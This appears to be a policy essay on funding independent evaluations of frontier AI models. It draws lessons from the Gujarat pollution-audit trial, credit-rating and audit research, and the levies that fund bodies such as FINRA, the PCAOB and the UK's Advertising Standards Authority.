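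The political fight continued despite the good science. In 2018 the EPA, under new leadership, proposed a rule to limit its use of studies whose raw data were not public, and the six-city study was an obvious target. The agency finalized the rule in January 2021, and a federal court threw it out a few weeks later.

An AI version of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) could take half its money from a levy on labs and half from the government, with one committee commissioning evaluations and another reviewing them. This arrangement would best suit research into test methods, because HEI studies pollutants and does not pass or fail a particular company's engine. A lab awaiting a verdict on its newest model would have far more at stake than a car maker awaiting a study of soot. HEI's reviews also take months or years, which is too slow for the labs' release schedules.

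HEI's sponsors also wanted different things. A regulator looking for grounds to act and an industry hoping to avoid new limits could each object if the institute favoured the other. If a government and its labs both mainly want to stay ahead of China, splitting the budget between them would give much less protection against bias.

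## Does the payer change what an evaluator finds?

Reformers who want to stop labs from paying their evaluators directly assume that evaluators go easier on whoever pays them. The strongest test of that assumption is a randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and a firm caught cheating could lose its certificate.

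*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how badly audits worked when plants hired their own auditors. These plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

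The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly moved about half the plants to a new system with four parts:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- Central payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
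- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy, from the second year: the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

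Auditors hired by the plants falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit in about 29% of readings. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. For airborne particles, auditors hired by the plants put only 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges put 59% above it. These auditors also placed 73% of particle readings just under the limit, presumably because a narrow pass looks believable and attracts little attention.

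Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come simply from more honest firms signing up. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, but only 14% of the back-checks fell there.

Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimated fall, which dropped to 0.11 standard deviations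 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

Gujarat later adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*, the regulator's revised scheme of January 2015 included random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, had helped pay for the trial.

### Which part of the reform worked

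Every plant in the new system got all the reforms together, so the trial can't show how much the central pool contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they thought the parts depended on one another. If a central pool paid auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. Random assignment would prevent this, but without back-checks a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. And back-checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired again.

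Two findings suggest that checking auditors and rewarding accuracy also mattered in their own right. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors at the comparison plants also reported more accurately after the colleges had recently back-checked one of their clients. Neither finding comes from a randomised comparison, so something else might explain it.

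The Gujarat trial is therefore good evidence for a package of assignment, fixed pay and routine checks, but much weaker evidence for a pooled fund alone. Auditors in the trial knew that any reading had a one-in-five chance of being repeated, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Kalkar and colleagues propose repeating an AI evaluation after a documented trigger, such as an incident. A pooled fund for AI should repeat evaluations at random, as the trial did, because a lenient evaluation may never produce a trigger.

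### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit-rating agencies once charged investors to see their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging bond issuers, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used that gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, Moody's rated the same bond higher on average. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category, and it saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

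S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, so a general change in its methods is a less likely explanation for the increase. A large client's fee may affect a verdict much more than a small client's.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switches and finds that after agencies began charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that charged investors. Their more optimistic ratings also tended to precede higher profits. The paper's explanation is that a contract with the issuer gave the agency better private information.

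This is the best empirical argument for letting labs pay evaluators directly, since AI evaluators also depend on private information. But METR's unpaid work at Anthropic shows that a lab can share such information without paying the evaluator. A pooled fund could therefore get evaluators the same information by requiring each lab to sign an access agreement with its assigned evaluator.

### Adding a rival with a different payer

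Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, used a sample of 588 companies from 1999 to 2011 to study how S&P's ratings changed when Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, began rating the same companies. S&P's ratings became about three times more responsive to changes in credit risk, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the same title. Egan-Jones didn't choose companies at random, so the timing could partly reflect other changes. However, S&P seemed to respond only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating, which fits Xia's explanation that S&P feared for its reputation.

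Competition from another issuer-paid agency had the opposite effect. The digest describes earlier research in which the growth of Fitch, which also charges issuers, led S&P and Moody's to issue more generous and less informative ratings. Issuers could take their business to Fitch but couldn't stop investors from paying Egan-Jones. More competition among lab-paid evaluators could therefore make their verdicts worse, while even one well-funded evaluator that labs don't pay might improve everyone's work. A government institute or a donor-funded group such as METR could fill this role, provided it had access to the same models.

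Investor-paid rating agencies aren't always stricter than issuer-paid ones. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with three issuer-paid agencies. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate. Evidently, an agency's skill and habits can affect its ratings more than who pays for them.

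Investors also have preferences about ratings. A fund that already owns a bond, for instance, would rather not see it downgraded. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) concludes that such preferences probably bias investor-paid ratings, although scrutiny by a company's other investors can offset the bias. Public and philanthropic funders of AI evaluators will also have preferences that could bias findings, so they too will need watching.

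### The ratings failure of 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. The rating agencies earned large fees for rating these securities, and a small number of banks paid much of that money. When American house prices fell, many highly rated securities collapsed.

Treasury & Risk's *Big spenders rank higher* (2011) reports a study of 30 years of Moody's data by scholars at three American universities. No government debt rated A had defaulted, compared with 1.8% of A-rated corporate bonds and 27.2% of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans. Countries and cities paid about half as much for ratings as issuers of the riskier debt, and they received harsher grades.

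Issuers also paid for the corporate ratings, which held up far better, so payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation. The agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, so even an honest agency using them would have made serious mistakes.

Research by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues cite, gives more reason to suspect that the fees influence ratings. At one rating agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that handled new business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. At least some people at the agency seem to have had a more accurate view than its published ratings reflected.

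Evaluating AI resembles rating mortgage securities more than rating ordinary corporate bonds. The products are new and complicated, there is no long record of failures to test predictions against, and a few large clients could supply most of the evaluator's income. Payment by labs may therefore cause a larger bias than the modest one Jiang and colleagues found in bond ratings from the 1970s.

### Factory inspections

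Large retailers hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, and either the retailer or the factory pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits that one company carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries.

Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, a drop from about 6.5 violations per audit to 5.9. The analysis compared audits of the same factory over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories. It also adjusted for features such as the size of the audit team and whether the auditors had given warning.

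The study was observational, and nobody repeated the inspections to establish the true number of violations. The retailer usually decided who paid. Interviews suggested that this decision didn't depend on a factory's record, but a retailer might still have paid for audits at factories that worried it at the time. Short and colleagues mainly studied auditors' backgrounds and used the payer only as a control variable, so they tested the result about payers less thoroughly than their main results.

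Even if bias explained the whole 8%, other factors mattered about as much. All-female teams reported 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams reported 7% more. Teams reported 4% fewer when a member had inspected the factory before. A fund that chose its evaluators carelessly could easily lose what it gained by changing the payer.

The effect is far smaller than in Gujarat, probably because the circumstances were less corrupt. One large auditing company employed all of these inspectors, and it had to satisfy retailers as well as factories. Most frontier AI evaluators are probably more like these inspectors than like Gujarat's cut-price auditors, because their future work also depends on their reputation among researchers and governments.

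### Drug trials and the choice of questions

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by a network that assesses medical evidence, combined the findings of 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

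The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of the usual measures of quality, and somewhat better on blinding (hiding who has received the real treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the optimism came from how the researchers described their findings. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) adds that a sponsor can influence a study by how it frames the question and designs the trial. If a company tests its drug against a weak competitor, researchers could carry out the trial perfectly and still get a flattering answer.

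Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, but the review rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Companies may also prefer to sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to succeed, which would produce some of the same pattern without any distortion.

A similar problem could arise in AI if a lab helped decide what its evaluator tested. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models. Such a company has a reason to write tests that suit its clients' strengths. The paper argues from incentives and doesn't measure bias, but the drug evidence makes the worry reasonable. Checking whether an evaluator scored a test correctly would not reveal that it had chosen a test that favored the lab.

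### Bias that auditors don't notice

Auditors can favour a client without being dishonest. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases in which the rules allowed no clear answer. The half who read that the company under audit had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the half who read that an outside investor had hired them. The cases were hypothetical, and no real fee depended on the answers.

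A second experiment tested whether money was the cause. The researchers recruited 112 people through newspapers and campus flyers and put them into groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a company, each with an agent. The agents first advised their clients, then privately gave the researchers an estimate of the company's value. They could earn extra money if this estimate was close to a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million.

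Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents had apparently persuaded themselves of their low valuations. They believed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Some agents received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for future business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates. With only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even the agents on flat fees favoured their clients, although they had nothing to gain from it.

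In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and some never met their clients. The private estimates still differed by about $5 million depending on whom the agent served. Agents who hadn't met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance.

These results are evidence against relying on a fixed fee alone. An evaluator with guaranteed income may still favour the lab if it thinks of the lab as its client. Having an administrator select and instruct the evaluator addresses this bias better, because the evaluator then answers to someone who wants to know the truth. But an embedded team that spends months among a lab's engineers may come to share their views, whoever pays its salaries.

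### How far reputation and legal liability help

Supporters of client-paid auditing can point to research that finds little or no harm from larger fees. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied American companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that such a company will survive must say so publicly, which the client usually hates. Auditors who earned more from a client were no less likely to issue this warning. The researchers thought that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the value of the fees.

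The study shows that a larger fee didn't make auditors more lenient. But every auditor in it was working for a paying client, so it doesn't show whether they would have been stricter if someone else had hired them.

Liability also depends on someone discovering the mistake. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, shut down after its 2002 conviction for obstructing justice over its work for the energy company Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. The auditors in the first experiment by Moore and colleagues had recently come from Andersen and were unusually wary, rejecting the proposed accounts nearly three-quarters of the time. Even so, they were more lenient when they imagined the company had hired them.

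Customers can sometimes correct for bias themselves. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, by Badoer, Demiroglu and James, found that bond investors demanded higher interest when an issuer-paid rating was more favourable than an investor-paid one. James had worked as a paid expert in litigation for S&P, an issuer-paid agency, which if anything adds credibility to a finding that investors distrust issuer-paid ratings. But the investors needed a second rating for comparison, and the public seldom gets two independent reports on the same unreleased AI model.

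Duflo and colleagues also thought reputation would work better in a market with a few large auditors than in Gujarat, where dozens of small firms competed. They added that recent American experience showed reputation wasn't enough without regulatory oversight. Frontier AI has few evaluators, so reputation should help. The legal deterrent is weaker in frontier AI, because courts have had little chance to decide when an evaluator is liable for a careless report.

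### What carries over to AI

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare lab-paid evaluations of AI models with independent ones. In their January paper, Brundage and colleagues called the evidence on alternative payment models limited and declined to recommend one. The case for changing the payer therefore depends on evidence from other industries, some of which applies to AI better than the rest.

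Back-checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later, repeat the measurement with the same equipment and compare the two numbers. Some AI tests, such as a fixed set of questions with known answers, are nearly as easy to repeat, as long as the lab keeps the same version of the model available.

The results of tests for dangerous abilities depend heavily on how hard the evaluator tries. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 attempts to break into a computer network and reports that it failed every time. A more determined team might give the model better tools and more computing time, and get in. The first report contains no false statement, and rerunning the same test would only confirm it. To check the finding usefully, a second team would need to start afresh, at nearly the full price. If an evaluation cost $4 million, repeating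 one in five would add an average of $800,000 to the cost of each.

The second team would also need the lab to give it the same access as the first, whereas the regulator in Gujarat could simply send someone to the factory.

Two careful teams may disagree about what the same evidence means, as METR and Anthropic did over Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Paying evaluators for accuracy, as Gujarat did, would be risky for such judgements, because evaluators rewarded for agreeing with a second opinion would learn to give the conventional answer. Paying for accuracy would suit narrower predictions that can be checked later, such as whether anyone will bypass a model's safeguards within three months.

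Honest reports also changed behaviour in Gujarat mainly where a serious penalty was likely, and the voluntary White House Accord carries none.

A pooled fund could measure the effect of payment as it grew by randomly choosing some evaluations to pay for and assign, leaving the labs to commission the others, and having a second team repeat them all. If payment and assignment by the fund cut wrongly favourable verdicts from 29% to 5%, as in Gujarat, about 35 evaluations in each group would probably be enough to detect the change. Detecting a difference of 29% against 21%, like the one among the professional auditors, would take about 450 in each group. With six labs each releasing a model every two months, the smaller trial would last about two years and the larger about 25.

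## How other industries charge and collect levies

A pooled fund for AI evaluation would need a reliable income. Other industries have collected levies for similar purposes for decades, and the seven bodies below do different jobs. FINRA regulates American stockbrokers, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces rules that keep the power grid running. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades how well American utilities run their reactors. The International Accord is an agreement between clothing brands and unions on safety in garment factories. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on complaints about advertisements, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes American accounting rules.

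The latest totals for the three financial bodies come from FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) for FINRA, Ho's *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) for the PCAOB, and CFO Dive (2026) for the FASB.

| Body | Levy base | Who sets the budget | Who approves it | Who collects | If a firm doesn't pay | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Revenue, licensed staff and trading volume | FINRA | Its own board; fee changes go to the SEC | FINRA | Suspension or loss of membership | $1,089 million in regulatory fees (2026 budget) |
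| PCAOB | Market value of listed companies; capital of brokers | PCAOB | SEC | PCAOB | Interest, no clean audit opinion, report to the SEC | $306 million (2026) |
| NERC | Electricity load | NERC and six regional bodies | NERC's trustees, then the federal energy regulator | NERC or the regional body | Referral to the federal energy regulator | $26.7 million in one region (2027 draft) |
| INPO | Reactor sites and units | INPO | Its own board | INPO | Loss of membership, which endangers insurance | About $100 million (2010) |
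| International Accord | Volume of clothing bought | Committee of brands and unions | The same committee | The Accord | Binding arbitration | At most $500,000 a year per brand (2013 agreement) |
| ASA | Advertising spending | ASA and its funding boards | The funding boards | The funding boards | No penalty, because payment is voluntary | Roughly £10 million a year |
| FASB | Market value of listed companies | Its parent foundation | The foundation's trustees; the SEC reviews the fee | PCAOB | Same as for the PCAOB | About $29 million (2026) |

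### Fixing a rate or fixing a budget

FINRA sets its fee rates first and then works within the revenue they raise. Its gross income assessment is a yearly charge on a firm's revenue, at rates that vary by revenue band. The personnel assessment is charged per licensed representative, at a lower rate for large firms. The trading activity fee is based on the firm's monthly trading volume. Regulatory fees like these supply about two-thirds of FINRA's revenue.

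FINRA's fees bring in more when markets are busy. It budgeted for $1,461 million of operating revenue in 2025 and received $1,616 million, net of rebates. In March 2026 it returned $100 million of the 2025 fees to its members, having already returned $50 million of the 2024 fees. In a slump, revenue could fall short just as struggling firms were tempted to cut corners.

FINRA could probably withstand a slump, because its board aims to hold at least a year's spending in reserve. The reserve was originally funded by the sale of the Nasdaq stock exchange. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), investment returns supplied $222 million of that year's $253 million net income. A new AI body would start without such a reserve and would have to build one from its first few levies.

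The PCAOB first sets the total it will collect, then divides it among companies. Under the PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding*, a listed company's share is its average market value over the previous year, divided by the combined value of all the companies that pay. Ordinary companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing, and investment funds count at a tenth of their value. If share prices halved across the market, the PCAOB would still collect the same amount, and a company whose value fell in line with the others would get the same bill.

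A smaller levy of this kind shows the arithmetic. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), the FASB's sister body, writes accounting rules for American states and cities. Brokers that trade municipal bonds pay for it, and FINRA collects the money. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-08* (2026) gives the real figures for 2026, to which the last step below adds an imaginary broker:

- GASB's budgeted expenses are $20,021,800.
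- Its parent foundation contributes $4,267,100 from excess reserves, which leaves $15,754,700 to collect.
- FINRA collects a quarter of that, $3,938,675, every three months.
- A broker with 2% of the quarter's municipal bond trading owes 2% of $3,938,675, or $78,773.50.

Without the money from reserves, the same broker would owe $100,109. If it stops trading municipal bonds next quarter, it owes nothing and the other brokers make up the difference. FINRA doesn't send bills under $25, so a broker is billed only if it accounts for at least about $1 in every $158,000 of trading.

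An AI body that set its budget first could count on the same total even if the labs' revenue fell. But if one lab left, the others would owe more. If six labs shared a $300 million budget equally and one left, the other five would each owe $60 million instead of $50 million, and would have a new reason to press for cheaper evaluations.

The levy base also has to be hard to manipulate. The PCAOB takes market values from established data providers, so a company can't lower its bill by underreporting its value. Market value would suit AI less well, because Google's levy would reflect its advertising business as well as its models, and a lab without publicly traded shares has no market price.

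### Charging someone other than the inspected firm

The PCAOB inspects audit firms but gets most of its money from their clients. According to Ho, listed companies owe $280.3 million of the $306.0 million fee for 2026, and brokers owe the other $25.7 million. Audit firms also pay registration and annual fees, but these are much smaller. An audit firm that resents a harsh inspection therefore has little power over the PCAOB's income. Similarly, brokers fund GASB, while states and cities follow its rules.

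The nearest equivalent for AI would be a charge on the labs' customers, which Thomas's charge on compute providers would partly achieve. But customers aren't neutral. Listed companies may prefer less thorough audits because they cost less, and businesses that depend on an AI model may not want an evaluator to delay the next version.

NERC spreads its costs over everyone who uses electricity. WECC, the regional body for the western grid, gets its money from load-serving entities (the utilities and other companies that supply power to users), according to its *Business Plan and Budget*. Federal law authorises the charge, and each supplier pays based on how much electricity its customers use.

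Data centres now complicate levies based on electricity use. In *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026), APPA, LPPC and TAPS, which represent public utilities and other power buyers, asked NERC how growing demand, particularly from computing, would affect the total charge and how it is divided. If a utility supplies 5% of a region's electricity and a new data centre doubles its load, its share of the levy rises to about 9.5%, even if the data centre is easy for the grid to handle. A levy on AI computing power would have a similar weakness, because a lab could use a lot of computing on harmless products.

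The same groups asked NERC to show that higher spending would produce measurable results. Labs would surely, and reasonably, ask the same of an AI body. NERC's process at least lets outsiders see who is asking. The Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), another regional body, invited comments on its draft 2027 budget before taking it to its own board. According to MRO's *Draft 2027 Business Plan and Budget Available for Review and Comment* (2026), the budget next goes to NERC's trustees and then to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which usually rules in October or November. The draft limits the increase in the region's charge to 1.9%, partly by drawing $1.6 million from reserves.

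### How the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget

A fixed formula protects how a levy is divided, but whoever approves the total can still reduce it. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) shows that this influence begins months before the PCAOB's board votes on its budget. The PCAOB sent the SEC an outline of its plans in March 2025, and the SEC replied with guidance. SEC staff then reviewed a preliminary budget in a series of meetings, and on 26 November the SEC responded with a "passback" letter. The PCAOB's board voted on the budget on 19 December.

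The PCAOB's board voted unanimously for a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). It also cut the chair's salary to about $323,000 and the other members' to about $317,000. *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (CFO Brew, 2026) gives the previous salaries as $672,676 and $546,891. In November 2026 the board adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC approves it, the budget will have fallen by 12% in two years.

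The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the cuts fiscal discipline and said the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies and brokers, as quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Companies can't refuse to pay the fee, so somebody needs to question the spending, and Atkins had already objected to the board's salaries in 2007. There is no sign that audit firms arranged the cuts. But Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that the cuts could reduce the number of audits the board inspects and make it harder to match private-sector pay. The board was also in a weak position to resist because it had just survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025).

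Automatic federal spending cuts apply to the PCAOB, although taxes don't fund it. The White House budget office requires it to hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million. This has little practical effect this year, because the board can now spend the $22.8 million it held back in 2025. A law for AI could exempt the levy from such cuts and guarantee a minimum budget, as Thomas proposes.

FINRA has more freedom from the government. Its own board approves its budget, though it files proposed fee changes with the SEC. In 2024 it filed a plan to raise fees from 2025 to 2029, with most of the increase phased in from 2026. An AI evaluation body with a similar multi-year plan wouldn't have to argue about its income every year.

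But FINRA's independence from government also gives its members more say in how it is run. For 2026 it cut budgeted operating expenses by about 10% and headcount from 4,382 to 3,812, while expecting revenue to exceed spending by $165 million that year. FINRA attributes the cuts to greater efficiency, which may be right, but firms with representatives on its board benefit when it spends less and returns the difference.

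### Limits on fines

A regulator that keeps the fines it imposes has a financial incentive to find violations. FINRA's budget therefore assumes no income from fines, and FINRA says it sets no minimum amount of fines to collect and ignores fines when deciding staff pay. It accounts for fine money separately, and the board or its finance committee must approve every use, for listed purposes such as new technology, investor education and rebuilding depleted reserves.

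These rules weaken the incentive but don't fully remove it. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts the year's fines at $74.2 million and the spending that fines could pay for at $84.9 million. FINRA covered the $10.7 million shortfall from reserves and operating surpluses, money it could have kept if it had collected that much more in fines. NERC avoids most of this problem by using penalties to reduce later charges. An AI body could send the fines it collects to the Treasury, which would also keep the labs from getting the money back as lower levies.

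### Making firms pay

The PCAOB charges 6% annual interest on bills more than 30 days old. A stronger incentive to pay is that an auditor generally may not give a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company owes the fee. The PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a one-time exception of up to 15 business days for a company that needs the opinion for an SEC filing or to issue securities. The securities laws require companies to pay the fee, and after 90 days the PCAOB may report the debt to the SEC.

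This rule was controversial when the PCAOB adopted it. In the PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Accounting Support Fee Rules*, a board member expressed reservations about involving auditors in collection but accepted the rule as a reasonable way to secure payment. Auditors don't have to investigate whether a company has paid, because they can rely on its word.

A similar rule could bar AI evaluators from making favourable public statements about a lab that was behind on its levy, while still letting them publish unfavourable findings. The lab would then gain nothing by withholding the money during an evaluation. It might still dispute the bill to buy time if the levy followed the PCAOB's rules, which suspend the penalties while a company's petition is pending. A short deadline for deciding petitions would limit the delay.

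FINRA can suspend or cancel the membership of a firm that doesn't pay its fees. The Cato Institute points out that expulsion may amount to exclusion from the securities business. A similar penalty for a lab would mean barring its models from the market over an unpaid bill. Few governments would want to do that to a major company, so charging interest and withholding the evaluation verdict look like more credible penalties.

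The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gets reactor owners to pay without any law requiring it. The industry founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Members pay dues based on how many sites and reactors they operate. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, so leaving INPO would be very expensive.

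The utilities also have a direct stake in one another's safety. If damages from an accident at any American reactor exceed the owner's first layer of liability insurance, federal law can require every other owner to pay up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Even a utility that wanted leniency from INPO would therefore want it to be strict with the others. AI labs don't share liability in this way, although insurers could create part of this incentive by requiring member labs to pay the levy and accept evaluation.

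INPO is a weaker model of public accountability. Industry executives dominate its board, and it keeps its plant ratings confidential. It also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost entirely through part of the reactor vessel's steel lid. Government inspectors had missed the damage too.

The International Accord relies on a contract that clothing brands and unions first signed in 2013, after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Under the original version, each brand paid up to $500,000 a year for five years, depending on how much clothing it bought from Bangladesh. The brands funded the scheme, but they and the unions held equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran it, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee appointed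 a safety inspector who worked for none of the parties, and the agreement barred the committee from interfering with the inspector's work.

A clothing brand that broke the 2013 Accord on factory safety in Bangladesh faced binding arbitration, and courts could enforce the award. Unions brought two cases in 2016, over factory repairs rather than unpaid fees. Both were settled, one for more than $2 million. The founders of SAFA, the labs' planned standards body, could sign a similar contract, but they would have to share control of the budget with people outside the labs. The contract also couldn't bind a company that declined to sign. Most large American retailers stayed out of the Accord and set up a rival scheme with weaker obligations.

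### Advertising's separate collector

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is funded by a levy on advertisers, but it doesn't know which advertisers pay. The advertising industry created the ASA in 1962 and added the levy in the mid-1970s, when the government was threatening to regulate advertising by law. A separate company, the Advertising Standards Board of Finance, collects the money, and a sister company does the same for television and radio. The standard levy is 0.1% of the cost of advertising space or airtime, so an advertiser that buys £1 million of either pays £1,000. The advertiser's agency usually adds the levy to its bill and passes the money to the collecting company.

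The funding companies give the ASA its budget but not the list of payers. When a viewer complains about a supermarket's advertisement, the ASA's staff and the council that decides the case can't tell whether the supermarket has paid, so they can't reward it for paying. The supermarket also can't easily threaten them with the loss of its money, because it would have to take that up with the funding companies.

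An AI body couldn't copy this fully. Britain has thousands of advertisers, but the leading AI labs are few and well known, so anyone could use a published formula to estimate what each one owes. A separate collector could still hide late payments and billing disputes from the people who evaluate models. Under Kalkar and colleagues' design, the fund administrator both collects the levy and assigns the evaluators, so the office choosing a lab's evaluator would know if the lab was disputing its bill. Moving collection to another office would prevent this at little cost.

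The separation doesn't protect the ASA from the industry as a whole. Trade bodies for advertisers, agencies and media companies run the funding boards, which agree the ASA's budget and appoint its chair. If the industry wanted a weaker regulator, it could underfund the ASA without knowing anything about individual cases. Independent members hold the majority on the ASA's council, which protects its rulings more than its budget.

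Because the levy is voluntary, it also depends on habit and convenience. Agencies collect it almost automatically, but many small businesses now buy online advertising directly from platforms, with no agency to add the charge. The industry keeps paying largely because stricter government regulation could follow if the system fails. The ASA can't fine advertisers, but it publishes its rulings, asks media companies to refuse offending advertisements and refers advertisers who still won't comply to public authorities.

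### From donations to a compulsory accounting fee

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, once depended partly on gifts from the people who had to follow them. Its parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, sold publications and raised voluntary contributions, including from accounting firms and large companies, so a company that disliked a proposed rule could stop giving.

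Donors to a standard-setter might expect influence in return. In early 2001 Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman, asked Enron to give $500,000 over five years to the International Accounting Standards Board, whose trustees he chaired. David Duncan, the Arthur Andersen partner in charge of Enron's audit, told colleagues by email that Enron's chief accounting officer was inclined to agree because the company wanted more influence over rule-making. The officer also wanted to know whether the money would bring formal or informal access to the process.

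Enron collapsed that December without making the donation. Senator Carl Levin disclosed the email in February 2002, during Congress's investigation of the company. Volcker had sought the money to support an independent board, and there's no evidence that he offered anything in return. The email showed only how one prospective donor saw the request, but a standard-setter that has to ask companies for money can't control their reasons for giving it.

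In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress replaced voluntary contributions to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) with a compulsory fee. The law makes a recognised standard-setter's whole budget payable from the fee, according to the SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board ("FASB") Accounting Support Fee* (2025). The trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation approve the budget, the SEC reviews the fee, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) bills companies under its own formula. The FASB therefore no longer has to ask the companies affected by its rules for donations or collect payment from them.

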